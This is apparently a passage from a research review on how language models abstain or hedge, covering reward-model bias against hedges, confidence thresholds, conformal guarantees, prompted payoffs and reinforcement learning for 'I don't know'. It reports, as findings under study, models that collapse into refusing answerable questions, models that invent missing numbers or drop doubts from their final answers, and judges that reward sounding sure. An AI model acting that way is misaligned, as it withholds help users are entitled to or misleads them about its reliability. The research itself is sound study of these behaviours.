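Four of the five judge models accepted fewer answers when the answers were hedged, though the size of the drop varied greatly. Adding words of certainty didn't help either, so these judges favoured plain statements over emphatic ones. Some hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", were so strong that a judge might have mistaken the answer for a refusal. All five models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

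The same researchers had Llama 3 70B compare replies from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. It chose GPT-4o's replies 58.6% of the time when neither model's replies contained hedges. After the researchers added doubt to GPT-4o's replies, it chose them only 22.8% of the time, which would have led a developer relying on this judge to pick the weaker model.

It is less clear whether human raters penalize hedges. In the same study, nine people marked 100 answers each, with three people for each style of wording. Their verdicts matched the established ones for 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of hedged ones. But they could compare every answer with a reference. People who choose between two replies to produce training data often have no reference, and they may favour the reply that sounds surer. The reward models' penalty could come from such choices, but Fein and colleagues did not trace its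 source.

They did find a way to reduce it without retraining the reward models. They subtracted a reward model's average activations for flat answers from those for hedged answers, which gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ for hedging, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of every new reply before the model computed its score:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

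After this change, the reward models tended to score the unhedged version higher when they had ranked the right answer above the wrong one, and the hedged version higher when they had not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

The correction worked less consistently on explicit confidence labels. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how well the label that a reward model scored highest correlated with correctness. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, which needed a weaker correction. They did not train a chatbot with the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether a chatbot trained this way would hedge more often when it is wrong.

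## Withholding answers below a confidence threshold

A separate program can apply a confidence threshold to a model's finished answers and replace those that fall below it with "I don't know", so the model itself doesn't have to abstain. A developer can then change the threshold without retraining anything, and raising it never lets more answers through.

### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on what errors and abstentions cost. Suppose a shop's chatbot answers questions about refunds. A wrong answer costs the shop £40 on average, passing the question to staff costs £6, and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, releasing it has an expected cost of $40(1-p)$ pounds. That is below £6 when $p$ is above 0.85. With $c_e$ for the cost of an error and $c_a$ for the cost of abstaining, the program should release an answer when

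$$p > 1 - \frac{c_a}{c_e}$$

C. K. Chow worked out this rule in 1970 for recognition systems that may reject an input. As long as the probabilities are accurate, choosing the cheaper action for every question gives the lowest total cost of any rule. If more expensive staff time raised the cost of a referral to £20, the threshold would fall to 0.5.

The scoring rule that Terven and colleagues use, with $1-\tau$ points for a right answer and a loss of $\tau$ for a wrong one, is a case of Chow's rule in which an error costs 1 and an abstention $1-\tau$. The average score per question then works out as

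$$\text{coverage} \times (\text{share of released answers that are right} - \tau)$$

A system that always abstains scores zero. Another system therefore beats it only if the share of correct answers among those it releases exceeds the threshold.

Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and selective risk. A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other for every possible threshold. The table has points from two such curves, which Terven and colleagues measured on the same 200 trivia questions, answered by Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. One curve uses a recalibrated version of P(True), the model's own judgement of whether its answer is true, and the other uses a selector trained for the purpose.

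| Threshold | Coverage, P(True) | Selective risk, P(True) | Coverage, selector | Selective risk, selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 46.5% | 22.6% | 45.7% | 16.1% |
| 0.65 | 41.0% | 23.2% | 42.3% | 14.2% |
| 0.75 | 23.5% | 17.0% | 33.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.5% | 0% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 0.90 | 0% | undefined | 10.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.95 | 0% | undefined | 1.3% | 0% |

The curve depends only on how well the confidence ranks the answers. Recalibration does not change the curve, but it changes which point on it a given threshold corresponds to.

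A stricter threshold doesn't always reduce the risk. Raising it from 0.60 to 0.65 slightly increased the risk under P(True), from 22.6% to 23.2%, because only two of the 11 answers in that band were wrong, a lower error rate than among the 82 answers above it. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves that accuracy among released cases never falls as the threshold rises if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than everything above it. With 11 answers, the exception here is probably chance. Doku also found a more serious exception in film recommendations, where confidence was based on how many ratings the system had. On ratings from a later period, raising the threshold lowered accuracy as often as withholding cases at random did, presumably because even many old ratings are a poor guide to tastes that have since changed.

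### A learned answer selector

Terven and colleagues built their selector from Qwen3-14B, the same model that answered the questions. The model gave four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and a program marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a list of accepted answers. The researchers then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, to predict these marks from the question and answer alone. They turned the adapter's scores into probabilities as they had for P(True), fitting the logistic function on another 500 questions.

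They tested the selector on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and compared it with the untrained model's recalibrated P(True) on the same answers. Averaged over the two thresholds and three training runs, the selector released 30.9% of the answers, compared with 20.2% for P(True). Of the released answers, 14.5% were wrong with the selector, compared with 23.0% with P(True).

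These averages combine two different improvements. The table shows each threshold separately and adds results on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. Scores are points per 100 questions.

| Test set and threshold | Coverage, P(True) | Risk, P(True) | Score, P(True) | Coverage, selector | Risk, selector | Score, selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | 4.8 | about 41% | 16.2% | 7.7 |
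| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.0 | 20.9% | 11.3% | 0.8 |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | −6.0 | 14.7% | 45.7% | −1.6 |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | −0.2 | 4.3% | 33.8% | −0.8 |

At a threshold of 0.65, the selector and P(True) released about the same number of TriviaQA answers, but the selector's answers contained fewer errors. Nearly all of the selector's extra coverage came at 0.85, where P(True) released two answers out of 2,000.

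The improvement came from better ranking. The selector's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.852, against 0.779 for P(True). As a control, the researchers used the same training labels to refit only the logistic function on top of P(True), which can't change the order of the answers. Coverage and risk stayed at 20.1% and 23.0%. The selector's advantage in average score was positive in all three training runs, and the 99% confidence interval excluded zero. (The researchers also trained the model itself to abstain by reinforcement learning, with inconclusive gains.)

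### Moving a threshold to new questions

On NQ-Open, the selector still beat P(True) on average, but it scored below a system that never answers. Only 54% of the answers it released were correct at the 0.65 threshold, and only 66% at 0.85.

This happened because the link between scores and probabilities didn't carry over from TriviaQA to NQ-Open. The researchers fitted it on TriviaQA and used it unchanged on NQ-Open, where the model answers far fewer questions correctly. Poor ranking doesn't explain the result, since the selector's AUROC on NQ-Open was 0.787, slightly better than that of P(True) on TriviaQA, where P(True) scored above zero.

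Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right on the questions used for fitting, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A score that maps to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, doubles those odds. On harder questions, where only 30% of the answers are right, the starting odds are 0.43 to 1, and the same score doubles them to 0.86 to 1, a probability of 46%. The program releases the answer anyway because the score still maps to 75%.

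A developer might try to compensate with a stricter cutoff. In a smaller test with 200 NQ-Open questions, 59% of the selector's answers with confidence above 0.65 were right, compared with 65% of those above 0.75. Accuracy was no higher above 0.85 (64%), though that figure is based on few answers. A cutoff of 0.75 would have roughly broken even for a user who needs 65% accuracy, but no cutoff in the test reached 85% accuracy.

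Strict grading accounts for part of the shortfall. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses from both datasets by hand and found 40 correct ones that the grading program had marked wrong because their wording wasn't on its list of accepted answers. Correcting these raised the selector's average NQ-Open score from −1.2 to −0.4 points per 100 questions (95% interval −1.5 to 0.6). Most responses went unreviewed, so the selector may do about as well as always abstaining, or slightly better, but even then answering would bring little benefit.

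The effect of moving a threshold between datasets also depends on the direction of the move. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, recalibrated P(True) for 12 checkpoints (saved training stages) of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A threshold of 0.75 fitted on TriviaQA and moved to PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things, released 29% of the answers and scored worse than abstaining on every question. A threshold fitted on PopQA and moved to TriviaQA was too cautious, which did less harm. The odds calculation predicts this pattern.

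One remedy is to label some answers from the new source and refit the probabilities. For one 7-billion-parameter model, Moon found that refitting on 200 labelled answers beat always abstaining at a threshold of 0.75 on a mix of TriviaQA and PopQA questions, but refitting on 100 did not. The unadjusted P(True) did far worse than either.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods set the threshold using held-out questions and give a proven limit on how often a specified event will occur on new ones. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, but the held-out questions and the new question must be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from a single source meet this condition.

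The simplest guarantee is on coverage, the share of questions that get an answer. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, rank held-out answers by confidence and set the threshold at a chosen rank. If there are 99 held-out answers and the threshold is the 40th most confident, a new answer is equally likely to land at any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 40% chance of being in the top 40 and being released. This holds even if the confidence scores are meaningless, so the guarantee does not ensure that the released answers are right.

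To limit errors, the developer has to know which held-out answers are wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 that uses conformal risk control to limit the probability that the system releases a wrong answer. If $W(\lambda)$ of the $n$ held-out answers are both wrong and above the threshold $\lambda$, the program takes the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{W(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

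where $\alpha$ is the limit that the developer wants. The 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the new answer is itself a released error. With 999 held-out questions and a limit of 10%, the threshold may let through at most 99 wrong answers.

This limit applies to all questions, including those the system declines. Users see only the released answers, and among those the error rate is

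$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{released}) = \frac{P(\text{released and wrong})}{P(\text{released})}$$

Suppose a system may release wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions. If it answers 40% of the questions, up to 0.10 / 0.40 = 25% of the released answers can be wrong. At 80% coverage, up to 12.5% can be wrong, and at 10% coverage, all of them can be. A developer who mistakes the limit for the error rate users will see could be badly misled.

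Xu and colleagues therefore aim at the error rate among released answers. They use Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{released}) = \frac{P(\text{released} \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right})}{P(\text{released})}$$

The ranking argument gives an upper limit for the denominator, the share of all answers released. Applying it to the right answers alone also gives a lower limit for the first factor, the share of right answers released. Suppose the threshold releases 40% of all answers and at least 55% of the right ones, and 60% of the held-out answers are right. Apart from a small correction for sample size, at least 0.55 × 0.60 / 0.40 = 82.5% of the released answers should be right.

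The proof has a gap because it treats the held-out accuracy as the true accuracy. If 60 of 100 held-out answers are right, the true share could easily be 52%, and the limit would drop to 71.5%. With thousands of held-out answers the difference becomes small, but the guarantee is still approximate.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a more careful procedure in an appendix to *I-CALM*, their paper on prompting. For each of 101 possible cutoffs, they count how many answers in the held-out set would be released and how many of those are wrong, then compute an upper confidence limit on the error rate. They set the limits so that all 101 hold at once with at least 95% probability, and pick the lowest cutoff whose limit is below the target. This directly bounds the error rate among released answers, provided that held-out and future questions are independent draws from the same source.

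One experiment applied this method to GPT-5 mini's stated confidence on PopQA, holding out about 2,850 questions. With the full prompt and a target error rate of 30%, the system released 43% of the remaining answers, and 24% of those were wrong. At a 20% target, it released 16%, and 14% of those were wrong. At a 10% target, no cutoff passed, so the system released nothing.

None of these guarantees would apply to NQ-Open if the threshold were set using held-out questions from TriviaQA. The proofs cover only exchangeable data, and the two sets of questions are not exchangeable.

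### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

A prompt can instruct the model to abstain when its confidence is below a stated threshold. This takes less work than the methods above because it needs no held-out answers or second program, but it assumes that the model will compare its own confidence with the threshold.

Terven and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to answer a trivia question only if its probability of being correct was above a given threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 reduced coverage, the share of the 200 questions it answered, only from 78.0% to 75.0%. Between 43% and 45% of the answers were wrong at every threshold.

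Zong and colleagues tried a fuller prompt, called I-CALM. They tell the model it will get 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and ask it for a confidence between 0 and 1. They also give it five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." When the model answers "I don't know", it must also give its best guess, so the researchers can check what it withheld.

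On PopQA, the prompt cut GPT-5 mini's coverage from about 97% to 56.4% and the error rate among its answers from about 53% to 35.5%. Removing the principles from the prompt raised coverage to 68% and the error rate to 42%. Without the request for a confidence estimate, the model answered only 25% of the questions.

However, GPT-5 mini did not follow the payoffs. With a reward of $\gamma$ for abstaining, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if $p - (1-p) > \gamma$, or $p > (1+\gamma)/2$. For a reward of 0.4, the threshold is 0.7. If the model had answered only above that threshold, more than 70% of its answers should have been right, but only 64.5% were. The table shows the results for other rewards, and its last two columns give the average points per question under the stated payoffs.

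| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Coverage | Answers right | Points earned | Points for always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 58.9% | 63.3% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 56.4% | 64.5% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 59.1% | 62.4% | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 60.5% | 62.1% | 0.46 | 0.80 |

Coverage stayed near 60% throughout, and the model scored higher than it would have by never answering only at the lowest reward. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 barely changed the error rate (41.8% before, 42.5% after), although at the higher penalty answering is worthwhile only above 99.4% confidence. With a reward of 40 points for "I don't know", no answer is worth giving, yet the model still gave about two thirds of the answers it could get right. The prompt seems to work by making abstention attractive in general, and the size of the payoffs seems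 to matter little.

It is also unclear whether I-CALM withholds the right answers. Zong and colleagues compared it with a program that ranks answers by stated confidence and releases the same number. For GPT-5 mini, 32.3% of the answers the program released were wrong, compared with 35.5% for I-CALM. The two were nearly level for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model (33.0% for the program and 32.2% for I-CALM), and I-CALM did better for Llama 3 8B (57.1% for the program and 51.5% for I-CALM). The paper reports that I-CALM improves the quality of abstention, measured as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, by 28.7%. That figure averages a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini, a gain of 16% for Gemini and a gain of 78% for Llama, so most of it comes from Llama, the weakest model.

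### Abstaining more without following the threshold

A model can therefore appear to follow a scoring rule when something else in the prompt is making it abstain more. Moon tested for this with the same 12 checkpoints. Each prompt stated a threshold $t$ and a scoring rule that gave $t$ for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the prompts also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

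At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention.

Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model with a fixed confidence in an answer can't withhold it at a threshold of 0.5 and then give it at 0.9. Without the extra line, the checkpoints made this reversal on 13.5% of the questions on average, and one did so on 40%.

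A model might fail to apply a threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being correct. To test for that, Moon gave the models the threshold and the probability that their answer was correct, then asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following the rule perfectly), the checkpoints averaged 0.04. Some of them relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability, so the test doesn't measure only rule-following. Qwen3-14B, one of eight other models in the study, scored 0.46. But when it had to decide about its own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 percentage points.

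The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested mostly abstained more at higher thresholds, so the flat response may be typical of smaller models. GPT-5 mini's response was similarly flat, but its reasoning was set to the minimum, which may also have contributed.

Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, with recalibrated P(True), and compared the result with the "I abstain" prompt on 500 questions.

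| Threshold | Coverage, prompt | Answers right, prompt | Coverage, external threshold | Answers right, external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The prompt produced nearly the same caution at every threshold. That suits a user who wants about 80% accuracy and accepts very few answers, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model withheld many answers worth giving. The external threshold scored clearly higher than the prompt at 0.5, while the difference was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9. The external threshold also had the advantage of using labels from the same 500 questions. It was fitted on four fifths of them at a time and applied to the rest. When it was fitted on labels from TriviaQA and applied to questions from PopQA, it did worse than the prompt at 0.75.

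## Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train the model itself to abstain, so that it needs neither an external threshold nor a prompt that states payoffs. The model then answers or abstains as it writes, and its training determines how readily it abstains.

### Learning from questions the model got wrong

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the reference answer to every question, including questions about facts it never learned. Zhang, Diao and colleagues argued in *R-Tuning* (2023) that this teaches models to guess. They had the model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the reference answer. They added "I am sure" to the training example if the two matched and "I am unsure" if they didn't, then fine-tuned the model on these examples. A variant that later papers use as a baseline replaces the reference answer with "I don't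 know" for every question the model got wrong.

R-Tuning trained three early open models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, to refuse 87% to 99% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions. When the models were given ordinary fine-tuning instead, they refused 1% to 35%. The test counted only refusals of unanswerable questions, so it didn't measure how often the models needlessly refused other questions.

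The labels are crude. If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, a single attempt has a 30% chance of labelling it "sure". More attempts don't necessarily help. One later version counts a question as unknown only if all 256 attempts fail, so a question with a 2% success rate has a 99.4% chance of counting as known. The model then learns to answer a question that it nearly always gets wrong. The labels also describe the model before fine-tuning, so they go out of date as training changes it.

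### Three rewards

Reinforcement learning doesn't need such labels because it scores the model's current responses. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It uses GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question and calculates an advantage for each one. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

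Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. If right answers earn 1 and everything else earns −1, both responses score −1 and the model learns nothing from the group. If abstentions earn 0 instead, the abstention scores above the group's average of −0.5, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. In a group that also contains right answers, abstaining beats the average only if wrong answers outnumber right ones.

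Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents with each question. In two of the runs in the table, they changed the reward for abstaining.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| Two rewards (right or not) | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
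| TruthRL, abstaining earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 32% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 24% |

With the standard rewards, TruthRL gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as the original model, and more right answers. Training with two rewards produced the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention.

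The reward for abstaining, $r$, determines how likely a model must be to be right before it should answer. As with the payoffs in the I-CALM prompt, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above $(1+r)/2$. The break-even point is 25% for $r=-0.5$, 50% for $r=0$ and 75% for $r=0.5$. A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer in the first two cases and abstain in the third.

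Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they judge the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 trains a model to maximize. For a user who values an abstention at half a right answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 does better, scoring 51.6 points per hundred questions against 49.2 for the model trained with 0.

### A sensitive setting

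Jha, Mahajan and colleagues varied this reward in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (January 2026) for two smaller models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B. The models answered medical exam questions that had four options and "I don't know" as a fifth.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite abstained | Granite's answers right | Qwen abstained | Qwen's answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
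| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49% | 0% | 61% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 50% | 6.5% | 64% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 71% | 16% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | undefined | 41% | 82% |

Qwen gradually became more cautious, and its remaining answers became more reliable. Granite went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining. At a reward of 0, 71% of the answers it still gave were right, so at least some questions were probably worth answering when the break-even point was 65%. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so the individual percentages are uncertain, but that can't explain a swing from 0% to 100% abstention.

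On open-ended mathematics problems, the same training left Granite's abstention rate at zero. The original model had answered "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its responses, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues then taught Granite to abstain with R-Tuning before the reinforcement learning, but this made it abstain too often. At a reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 44% of the problems and got 21% right, compared with about 50% for the original model. At a reward of 0, it abstained on 96%. But on the medical questions, the same two-stage training kept abstention between 4% and 8% at every reward from −0.5 to 0.1. Jha and colleagues call the reward a direct control over caution, but a developer would have to find by trial and error how each setting affects each model and task.

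In other experiments, changing the reward for abstaining had hardly any effect. In their 2026 paper comparing confidence estimators, Zhang and colleagues also used TruthRL to train three models on each of three sets of factual questions, with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. Qwen3-8B, for example, answered 79%, 78% and 77% of the TriviaQA questions, even though the break-even point rose from 25% to 75%. In the ninth combination, Llama on PopQA, a higher reward for abstaining raised coverage from 38% to 46% instead of lowering it.

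### Why a model can stop answering altogether

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation for total silence. In their analysis, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ and abstaining earns 0, so answering pays above a probability of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The model answers with probability $a=\text{sigmoid}(v)$, where $v$ is a number that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning usually also includes a penalty, based on a measure called KL divergence, for moving away from the original model. It acts as an anchor against this kind of drift. With $\beta$ for the anchor's strength and $v_0$ for the original value of $v$, training changes $v$ at a rate proportional to

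$$a(1-a)\,\bigl[\,p-\lambda(1-p)-\beta(v-v_0)\,\bigr]$$

The first two terms in the brackets are the expected reward for answering, and the last is the anchor's effect. Both are multiplied by $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. As the model stops answering, the reward signal and the anchor's effect both shrink, so almost nothing in training moves it back toward answering.

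This would do no harm if each question had its own $v$, since the model would stop answering only the questions below the break-even point. But a model uses the same weights for all questions, so the losses on unknown facts can also make it less likely to state facts it knows. Suppose $\lambda=3$ and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions (the known ones) and 20% on the rest. An answer is worth 0.6 on a known question and −2.2 on an unknown one, so answering everything averages −0.8. Answering nothing raises the average to 0. The training curve would show this as steady improvement, even though a model that answered only the known questions would average 0.3.

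Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right. In a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, and it took about 6,000 more steps for most of its answers to return. The models had to choose between answering and refusing with their first token, so it is unclear how far the result applies to refusals in free text.

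The experiments with Granite fit the condition that answering everything must lose points. The original Granite got 46.8% of the medical questions right when it had to answer, which is below the break-even points of 50% and 65% at which its coverage collapsed. Qwen got 67.5% right, which is above all four break-even points, and its coverage never collapsed.

GRPO also distorts the incentive to abstain when a model rarely answers. A typical group then has at most one answer among many abstentions, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. In a group of eight, a single wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5, and a single right answer has +2.65. Training therefore encourages answers that are more than 50% likely to be right, even if the designer set a penalty of 4.5 and a break-even point of 82%. The same cancellation occurs when the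 designer changes the reward for abstaining. This may partly explain why coverage barely moved in some of the TruthRL runs, although it applies only to questions the model rarely answers.

TruthRL's own experiments did not produce a model that always abstains. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, for which the distortion makes no difference, and that answering every one of its training questions may not lose reward overall. They propose requiring the model to give both an answer and a confidence during training, rewarding both, and applying the threshold only afterwards. This is similar to the rewards for stated probabilities described earlier.

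### Adjusting the signal to the question

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, kept abstention as a trained action but made its advantage depend on the question's difficulty. They sample eight responses to each question and calculate $\hat p$, the share of non-abstaining responses that are right. They then add $1-2\hat p$ to the usual GRPO advantage of each abstention. If a group has one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, $\hat p$ is 0.25 and the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.38 to 0.88. With three right answers, one wrong one and the same number of abstentions, it falls from −0.38 to −0.88.

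This strengthens the signal without moving the break-even point, because both versions favour abstention only when wrong answers outnumber right ones. If all eight responses are abstentions, there is no $\hat p$ and no adjustment, so TIAR can't get a model that has stopped answering to start again.

TIAR improved only slightly on TruthRL's plain rewards. Pan and colleagues measured F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines with the share of its abstentions that are justified. TIAR scored higher than the plain rewards on 17 of 31 test sets, in a single training run of 20 steps. The abstract reports that TIAR had the best F1 in five of six categories. In the detailed results, which give one test set per category, TIAR comes first or ties for first in two categories with Llama and three with Qwen3-8B, so the total reaches five only when the two models' counts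 are added together.

### Comparing methods at equal coverage

A model trained to abstain may make fewer errors because it answers fewer questions, because it chooses better which ones to withhold, or because it simply knows more after training. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations in October 2026. They applied an external threshold to the original model and adjusted it until it answered the same share of questions as the trained model. With $r_0$ for the original model's error rate and $c$ for coverage, the selective risk is

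$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

$G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have got wrong. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered.

Suppose the original model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. A method withholds the answers to 40 questions, 34 of which the model would have got wrong, so $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 0.85. That leaves 16 errors in 60 answers, a risk of 27%. If training also corrects a net four of those 60 answers, $G_{\text{ans}}$ is 4/60 and the risk falls to 20%.

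The original model would have got wrong 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined to answer, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. In the comparison of estimators described earlier, semantic entropy reached 84.6% without any training. TruthRL answered better in all nine combinations, with an average $G_{\text{ans}}$ of 5.1 percentage points, so its advantage over a strong external estimator came from better answers.

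Training for accuracy should be able to provide that benefit too. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for right answers only, then fitted a probe on each model's activations and withheld answers whose probe score fell below a threshold. They call this method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". The table shows the average selective risk at the coverage of each abstention-trained model. UCPO is another reinforcement learning method that adjusts rewards during training.

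| Compared with | Its own risk | Original model and probe | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a probe on the untrained model. TAPS beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, with an average risk 1.5 percentage points lower. This lead came from Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three models built for reasoning, on which TAPS won all nine comparisons by an average of 5.1 points. On the other two models, TAPS won eight of 18 comparisons, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The 27 comparisons also provide less evidence than 27 independent ones would, because the three TruthRL versions had nearly the same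 coverage.

TAPS has a clearer advantage in control over coverage, the share of questions a model answers, because its threshold stays adjustable. A model trained to abstain has a single level of coverage. Adding an external threshold can lower it but can't recover answers the model never gave.

Trained abstention still has practical advantages. The finished model doesn't need access to activations, ten extra samples per question, or a probe that developers must refit after every update. It can also adjust how often it abstains on new material, where external thresholds often fail. After training only on CRAG, Wei and colleagues' Llama model abstained on 69% of the questions in MuSiQue, a hard multi-step dataset on which the original model got 12.5% right. On GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, it abstained on 2.7% and got slightly more right than before (84.6% against 83.0%).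 R-Tuning transferred badly, abstaining on 91% of the same mathematics problems. Comparing trained abstention with TAPS on new subjects would be a better test than comparing them on questions from the datasets used for training.

### Questions that have no answer

Some questions call for abstention no matter how much a model knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give her dog. The prescription is for 5 mg per kilogram, but she doesn't mention the dog's weight. The usual confidence estimates can mislead here. If a model is sampled ten times and assumes a 20 kg dog each time, all ten answers will be 100 mg, and their agreement will make the dose look reliable. The useful reply is to ask for the weight, but a program that only releases or withholds the model's answers can't do that.

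AbstentionBench draws more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They fall into six overlapping groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing information, and unclear intent. A response counts as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for instance by asking for clarification or pointing out a false premise. A small Llama model classifies the responses, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

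Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, which are now old. Size made almost no difference to abstention among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Training for reasoning made abstention worse. On unanswerable questions, abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were built from. It also fell in mathematics, the subject of much of the reasoning training. In some of these tests, the researchers deleted everything in a problem except its final question, and the models often invented the missing numbers. Letting one model reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed level or declined.

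The models' reasoning often contained doubts that didn't appear in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Models may therefore have less trouble detecting unsolvable problems than abstaining from them, which would fit training that rewards only definite answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, with little increase in needless abstentions.

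Pan and colleagues ran part of the benchmark on three models from late 2025. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions each model abstained on, with one dataset per group.

| Type of question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Llama 3.1 8B with TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known answer | 100% | 95.7% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Unclear intent | 100% | 84.3% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Subjective | 85.7% | 92.9% | 100% | 92.9% |
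| Missing information | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% | 56.6% |
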